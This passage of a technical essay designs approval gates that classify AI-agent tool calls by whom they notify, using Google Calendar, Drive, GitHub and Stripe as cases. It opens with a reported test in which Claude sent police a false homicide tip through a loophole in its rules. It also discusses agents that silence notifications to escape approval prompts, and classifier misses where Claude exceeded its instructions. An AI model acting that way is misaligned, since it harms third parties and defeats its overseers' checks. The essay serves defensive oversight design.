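According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the test's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. A tip deletes nothing, so an agent that understands "destructive" as MCP's hint defines it could submit one without breaking the rule. The same gap would let an agent invite forty guests to a calendar event.

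Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior.

### Why accidental notifications would seldom be reported

None of these incidents shows harm caused by a built-in notification alone. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because the people involved would often have no reason to report it, or wouldn't know that an agent had caused it.

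Dana would see an ordinary invitation from a colleague and might assume that the colleague had sent it. The user would see that the meeting had moved as requested, and an engineer reading the logs would find a successful calendar update. The police tip was easier to recognize because the log contained an invented eyewitness account, which any reader could see was wrong. A log entry for moving a meeting to three o'clock looks correct even if the update sent forty unwanted emails.

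Most of these accidents also do too little harm to attract attention. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the Instinct case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had documented actual harm. The classification is AI-generated and isn't an official OECD view. Forty unnecessary meeting notices waste more people's time, but by that standard they probably wouldn't count as an incident either.

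Some serious accidental notifications might be recorded as other kinds of incident. If an agent invited a whole team to a meeting whose title mentioned a colleague's planned dismissal, the company would probably treat it as a confidentiality breach and investigate who had access to the calendar. It might never find out that a default setting caused the invitation to be sent, and it would have little reason to publish the details.

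Most user complaints in developer forums about unexpected calendar emails concern ordinary synchronization software. They show that API calls can trigger unwanted messages, but they don't measure how often agents cause them.

Vendors are better placed to count accidental notifications. From February 2027, Google will require agents to reach Calendar through its own MCP servers, so it could compare agents' calls with the emails that follow. It could then measure the share of invitations that an agent cancels or corrects within ten minutes. That figure would include some invitations that users changed their minds about and would miss mistakes that nobody noticed, but it would give a first estimate based on real guests.

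## How defaults and suppression parameters should change a call's class

Nobody has counted how often agents notify people by accident, so a company has to base its approval rules on how each service behaves. The main cases differ in almost everything an approval gate needs to know:

| Call | Trigger | Default | Can the caller suppress it? | Where the recipients are | What remains without the message |
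|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Calendar event through MCP | Guests on the event | Email to every guest | Usually | In the call or the stored event | A calendar entry, which may be missing or outdated outside Google |
| New Google Calendar event through REST | Guests on the event | No email | Usually | In the call | The same |
| Outlook event | Attendees on the event | Invitation to everyone | No | In the call or the stored event | Doesn't apply |
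| Drive share with a person or group | A new permission | Email | Yes, except for ownership transfers | In the call, or in the company's directory for a group | Access to the file |
| GitHub comment | Mentions and subscriptions | Notification | Mentions only, by changing the text | In the text and GitHub's subscriptions | The comment and subscribers' notices |
| Stripe card payment | An account switch, or an address in the call | Depends on the switch | Not from the call if the switch is on | In the call or the customer's record | The charge |

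Suppressing the email makes the most difference with Google Calendar, where the email can be the call's most serious effect. It changes little with Drive and Stripe, where the access or the charge matters more.

### Classing the change and the notification separately

A call that changes a record and also notifies people has two effects. The gate should class each effect and treat the call according to the higher class. Otherwise it can miss a harmful message when the change to the record is harmless.

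OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the rules for tools in its directory, apply similar reasoning to MCP's destructive hint. They don't allow an author to mark a tool as non-destructive just because its effects can be undone.

The following classes are one way to do this. The limits of five and 50 people are examples, and a company would choose its own.

| Class | Change to the record | Who gets a notification | Approval tier |
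|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Affects only the user, and the agent can restore the old state | Nobody | Run freely |
| Shared | Colleagues can see it, and a mistake is easy to correct | Up to five colleagues who already follow the record | Run and log |
| Consequential | Someone may act on it, or miss something by not knowing about it | Six to 50 colleagues, or anyone who has to act on the message | Ask a person |
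| Serious | Moves money, gives an outsider access or destroys something | Outsiders, more than 50 people or an unknown number | Ask and name the recipients, or refuse if nobody can answer |

To class a call, the gate would follow six steps:

1. Determine the effective setting from the agent's argument, the wrapper, the API and the account. If it can't, assume that the call notifies people.
2. Find the recipient set. This may require reading the stored event or scanning the text.
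3. Class the change to the record, including any harm to people who need to know about it but won't get a message.
4. Class the notification. A suppression parameter can lower this part, but only if it is reliable.
5. Take the higher of the two classes.
6. Run exactly the call it assessed, with the notification setting written out.

In code, the central part is short:

```python
def classify(call):
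    people = recipients(call)        # None if the gate can't find out
    change = class_of_change(call, people)
    if is_silent(call) and silence_is_reliable(call):
        notice = PRIVATE
    else:
        notice = class_of_notice(people)   # [] is PRIVATE, None is SERIOUS
    return max(change, notice)
```

Most of the work is in the helper functions, which have to reflect how each service behaves.

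### Finding the effective setting

Services differ in whether a call's argument overrides the default, so the gate needs a rule for each combination of tool and account type. In Google Calendar, the agent's argument overrides the API's default. In Stripe, the call can turn a receipt on but not off. Nylas ignores the argument for iCloud calendars.

Documentation sometimes only implies a parameter's default. Google doesn't state a default for `sendUpdates` when a program changes an event through the REST API, but elsewhere it tells developers to set the parameter to `all` or `externalOnly` if they want guests to get an email about a change. That suggests that leaving it out sends nothing, but Google doesn't guarantee this, so a gate shouldn't rely on it when the wrapper can pass `none`.

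A suppression parameter is reliable if the vendor documents a value that sends nothing and the company has confirmed this in a test with the same wrapper and kind of account. The documentation alone isn't enough for Google Calendar, because Google warns that some emails may still go out. Because a test can also miss a rare email, the gate should ignore the setting when one email would do real damage, for example on an event with a hundred customers.

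### Finding everyone a call would notify

The attendee list on a stored event can include entries that aren't third parties. If an event on the user's primary calendar has at least one other attendee, Google's MCP server automatically adds the user to the list, so a meeting with Dana has two attendees but only one third party. Google marks the user's own entry with `self` and meeting rooms with `resource`, so a gate can leave both out of the count. A mailing list among the guests needs the same caution as a group in Drive.

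An event without guests can also affect other people. Workato's *Google Calendar MCP server*, the documentation for a third-party server, lists a tool called `create_focus_time_event`, which blocks time for work and automatically declines meetings. This affects the organizers of those meetings, who may not be named in the call. The gate must check for conflicting meetings before it treats such an event as private.

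Composio's *Google Calendar* describes another set of agent tools, including a batch tool that can create, change or delete up to 1,000 events in a single request. If each event has one guest, no single event looks serious, but the batch could email 1,000 people. The gate should apply its limits to the batch total as well as to each event.

The list of recipients can also change while the call waits for approval. If the user approves a change on Monday to a meeting with three guests, the meeting may have 30 guests by the time the agent makes the change on Tuesday. The gate should check the list again just before the call and request approval again if the list has grown.

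### One calendar, three events

Suppose the user first asks the agent to reserve an hour on Wednesday to prepare for the budget review. The agent calls Google's `create_event` with a title and start and end times, and leaves out `notificationLevel`. The default is to email all guests, but this event has none, so nobody is notified. Because the change is also private, the agent can make the call without asking for approval.

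Next, the user asks the agent to add an agenda link to the review itself, which has twelve guests, all colleagues who use the company's Google Calendar. The call contains only the event's ID and the new description. The gate reads the event and finds the twelve guests. It also checks `notificationLevel`, which neither the agent nor the wrapper has set, so Google's default of ALL applies. A link in a shared event is easy to correct, so the change is in the shared class. But twelve colleagues would get an email, which makes the notification consequential, so the gate prompts the user.

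The agent could instead make the same change with `notificationLevel` set to NONE. If the company hasn't tested that setting, the gate still prompts for approval. If it has, the notification's class drops to private, but the call's class drops only to shared, because the link still appears on twelve people's calendars.

| Call | Change | Notification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve an hour, no guests | Private | Private | Run freely |
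| Add the agenda link, setting left out | Shared | Consequential | Ask |
| Add the link with NONE, not tested | Shared | Consequential | Ask |
| Add the link with NONE, tested | Shared | Private | Run and log |
| Move the review to three o'clock with NONE, tested | Consequential | Private | Ask |

In the last row, the gate still requires approval even though suppression works as documented. Google updates all twelve calendars, but a guest who looked at the calendar on Monday and gets no email may still turn up at ten. Moving the meeting can therefore cause problems even when no notification is sent.

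If two of the twelve guests worked for the supplier, adding the link without notifying the guests would also need approval. The link would appear on the outsiders' calendars, or might never reach them if they use another calendar system.

### Labeling the whole tool by its worst case

A company can build these rules into its tools in at least four ways. To compare them, suppose an agent makes 200 calendar changes a week. Fifty are on events with guests, and in 40 of those the user would want the guests to get a message. These figures are invented, but they show how the designs differ:

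| Design | Prompts a week | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the tool by its worst case | 200 | Three in four prompts concern events without guests |
| Label each call | 50 | The gate has to read stored events |
| Split the tool in two | 50 | The quiet tool has to refuse events with guests |
| Suppress unless a person approves | 40 | Guests may not hear about changes that affect them |

The simplest design gives the calendar tool one label, based on the most serious thing it can do. The label doesn't depend on guests or settings, and it accounts for every invitation as long as somebody has identified the worst case correctly. OpenAI advises developers to have agents pause for approval before side effects such as cancellations and edits. Taken literally, this advice would require approval for all 200 calls.

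This design depends on the label being right, and such labels are usually based on very little information. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), three language models gave each tool a risk level from 1 to 5 based only on its name and description. The rubric puts "minor reversible actions" at level 2, lasting changes at level 3 and irreversible actions at level 4. A tool that creates events could fit any of these. A person reviewed a tool only when the models' labels were at least two levels apart, so nobody would review a disagreement between levels 2 and 3.

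The worst-case label is still useful as a fallback. If the gate can't read the guest list because the calendar service is down, it should ask for confirmation.

### Labeling each call by its arguments

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to extend MCP, is the closest published guidance on classifying calls by their arguments. It argues that a tool's fixed hints must describe its worst case, which leads to unnecessary prompts and makes models avoid tools marked as destructive. For example, a file tool has to be marked as destructive even when the agent only wants to read a file.

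Under the proposal, the client would send the server the tool's name and planned arguments in a new request called `tools/resolve`. The server would return the tool's definition with hints adjusted to that call, and the client would use those hints to decide whether to ask the user. If the server didn't support the request, the original hints would still apply.

This would suit calendars well, because Google's server has information that a client lacks about who is on the stored event and what happens if `notificationLevel` is missing. The proposal as written wouldn't quite solve the problem, because the response would contain the same four hints, none of which covers notifications. The server could at least mark the agenda link as open-world when the event has outside guests and closed-world when it has none.

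The proposal gained a sponsor in January 2026, and the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that studies the hints lists it as a draft. In the meantime, developers can do something similar in their own code. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a tool's `needsApproval` setting can be a function that examines each call's arguments, as OpenAI's *人間の介入(HITL)*, a Japanese edition of its guide to human approval, explains. The function can wait for other requests to finish, so it can also look up the guests:

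```js
needsApproval: async (_context, { eventId }) => {
  const guests = await readGuests(eventId);
  return guests.length > 0;
}
```

The developer would write `readGuests` to exclude the user and any meeting rooms. This version prompts for every event with guests, which gives the 50 prompts in the table. If it skipped the prompt for tested silent changes when the guests don't need a message, the number would fall to 40.

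The `alwaysApprove` option in OpenAI's toolkit would defeat this design. An application can set it when a person approves a call, and it then approves the same tool for the rest of the run. It has the same weakness as Codex's "Allow and remember". An application that classes each call shouldn't offer the option for tools that can notify someone.

A company could also have a language model judge each call. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a judge that receives the tool's name, description and parameters and rates the call on five dimensions, including how easily someone could reverse it. None of the dimensions is about notifying people. If the call contained only an event ID and a new description, the judge's input would also leave out the twelve guests, unless the developer added the guest list.

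### Splitting the tool or making it silent

Another approach is to offer two tools, one that never notifies anyone and one that may. Workato's server partly does this by providing a separate tool for adding attendees to an event. OpenAI's guidelines require plugin authors to expose each operation a model can call as a separate tool, with its own description and hints.

Splitting the tool works with ordinary clients. A client that reads only fixed hints can run the quiet tool automatically and ask before running the one that notifies people, without any code specific to Google Calendar. The model also has to choose a tool by name, so the choice to notify people appears in the log.

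The split between notifying and quiet tools has to cover changes and deletions as well as new invitations. If the agent adds Dana through the notifying tool and later moves the meeting through the quiet one, Google may email Dana about the move. The quiet tool therefore has to read the stored event and reject the call if the event has guests.

The remaining design is to suppress notifications in the wrapper and require approval to turn them on. Some volunteers already build the first part. Glama's directory lists a calendar tool that doesn't send invitations unless the agent sets `send_invites` to true. Glama's *calendar_event_delete* describes another developer's tool, which sets `send_updates` to `none` unless the agent changes it.

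This design is simple because the gate needs to check only one argument. It also suits migrations and cleanups of old events, where nobody wants the messages. It is a poor choice for everyday meetings because every call that relies on the wrapper's default risks leaving guests on other calendar systems with a missing or outdated entry.

A company that writes its own wrapper should normally classify each call individually, because the wrapper then prompts about the right events and this adds one read per update. If the company uses a client it can't modify, splitting the tool is better.

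### Agents that choose silence to avoid a prompt

If silent calls run freely and notifying calls need approval, an agent can finish sooner by turning notifications off. Even an agent that intends no harm may respond to "this call would email twelve people and needs approval" by retrying with notifications set to NONE, and the second call succeeds.

Some products encourage agents to look for alternatives after a refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of its coding agent in which a classifier, a model that checks each action, replaces most approval prompts. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is instructed to find a safer path and not to work around the block. If an agent retries a blocked calendar change with notifications set to NONE, it is unclear which of the two it has done. Suppressing the message does less harm than sending it if nobody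 needed it, and more if the guests had to know about the new time.

In the example above, 40 calls a week should notify someone. If the agent silenced half of them to avoid waiting, the user would see only 20 prompts, and the guests of 20 meetings wouldn't hear about changes that concerned them. A company that tracked only the number of prompts would think its gate had improved.

The third step of the procedure removes most of this incentive. Moving the review is consequential even if guests aren't emailed, so it needs approval either way. The agent gains from silence only when guests don't need to hear about the change, as with the agenda link, and silence is usually better in those cases anyway.

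It also helps if the wrapper, not the agent, decides whether to notify guests. It could notify them about new times, new places and cancellations but not about corrections to the description, and leave exceptions to the user. It should also keep a list of changes that guests weren't notified about, which the user can check at the end of the week. A company could test whether its agent avoids prompts this way by running the same tasks in a simulated calendar with the gate on and off and comparing how often the agent chooses NONE.

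### Prompts that people approve without reading

The opposite risk is that users see so many prompts that they stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the actions they approve are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

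Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the command. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts about 5%. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. An invitation to the wrong person may be easier to recognize than a dangerous command. Still, the drop within a session is a strong reason not to label tools by their worst case. If an agent made all 200 calendar changes in one session, the user would have seen dozens of harmless prompts before reaching many of the ones that mattered.

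The simplest remedy is to prompt the user less often. If the user writes "set up a budget review with Dana on Thursday", they have already named the recipient and the purpose, so the gate could count that as approval to invite Dana, but it shouldn't extend the approval to anyone else. If the user had named every guest in 30 of the 50 cases, the gate would have to prompt them only 20 times.

The gate has to take this approval from the user's own words. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. It still missed 17% of the actions in a small set of 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The gate could make the same mistake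 with "Move the review", because the user may have forgotten that the event has twelve guests.

Anthropic's classifier would also have trouble with guests already on an event. Its input leaves out the results of earlier calls, so it wouldn't have the guest list even if the agent had just read it. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier similar facts about code, such as whether a change is going to a public or private destination. A calendar gate could likewise give it the list of recipients directly.

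When the gate does ask, the screen should show what the user needs to decide:

```
Move "Budget review" to Thursday 10 December, 15:00 (now 10:00)

Google will email 12 people
  Outside the company: Pat, supplier.example
  Colleagues: Dana and 10 others (show all)

[Move and email]   [Move without email]   [Don't move]
```

The outsider comes first because a mistake involving them is harder to repair. The middle button lets the user deliberately choose not to send a notification. If the service can't suppress notifications, as with Outlook, the screen should omit that button.

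Drafts can reduce the number of interruptions further. The agent could create events without guests during the day, then show the user one list each evening of the events and the people it is about to invite. In the example, the 50 prompts would become five daily lists of about ten events. This doesn't suit a meeting that starts in an hour. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people read plans more carefully. But they may also reject plans as a matter of taste, so the comparison doesn't prove that they would notice a wrong name.

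Some people already divide their attention similarly. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent write code without approving each step. But when the agent reviews a proposed code change on Kai's behalf, Kai switches back to approving its actions because the review affects another team.

### Keeping the labels current

A correct label can become wrong when a vendor changes its service, as GitHub did when it stopped notifying people about mentions in commit messages. The documentation can also change without making clear whether the service has changed. In August 2026, a Chinese edition of Google's Calendar MCP reference still described an unspecified notification level as "treated as ALL", while the current English edition describes the effect as depending on the action.

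A wrapper that sends the unspecified value instead of omitting the field depends on behavior that Google no longer defines, though Google may only have reworded the page.

The best protection is to pin the setting by having the wrapper always send `ALL`, `EXTERNAL_ONLY` or `NONE`. These calls would then work as before if Google changed the default. Pinning doesn't help if a vendor changes what a value does or stops honoring it, and Outlook and GitHub offer no value to pin.

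A call can also keep succeeding after a service changes how it handles notifications. When Google removed text-message notifications from Calendar, API calls that set them still succeeded and changed the event's other fields. Those messages went to users themselves, but a program that relied on them would have received no error when they stopped.

A company therefore has to test real deliveries. It could set up three recipient accounts: one inside the company on Google Calendar, one outside it on Google Calendar and one outside it on Outlook. A test program would invite all three to an event, move the event and delete it, once with each of the three settings. After each of these nine calls, the program would check all three accounts' inboxes and calendars.

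The calls with `ALL` are a control. If no email arrives after `ALL`, a spam filter may be blocking it, and an empty inbox after `NONE` doesn't show that `NONE` suppressed the email. The calendars need checking too, because an answer in *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API* claims that guests on Google Calendar usually get a calendar notification and no email, even when the setting is `all`. The tests must go through the agent's own wrapper, since a direct request to Google wouldn't reveal that the wrapper drops the setting.

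Between tests, one of these accounts can stay on a few real records, for example as a guest at a weekly meeting or a watcher of a repository, so that it receives the same notices as everyone else. If it gets a message after a call that the gate classed as silent, the company knows the label is wrong.

The gate can store the results with the label:

```json
{
  "tool": "update_event",
  "account_type": "Google Workspace",
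  "if_omitted": "ALL",
  "silent_value": "NONE",
  "recipients": "read the stored event",
  "last_tested": "2026-12-01",
  "expires": "2027-01-01"
}
```

When the label expires, the gate should go back to treating the call as one that notifies people, even if the call passes NONE. If somebody forgets to run the January test, the user gets more prompts until it is done. Without an expiry date, the gate would continue to rely on a setting that might no longer work.
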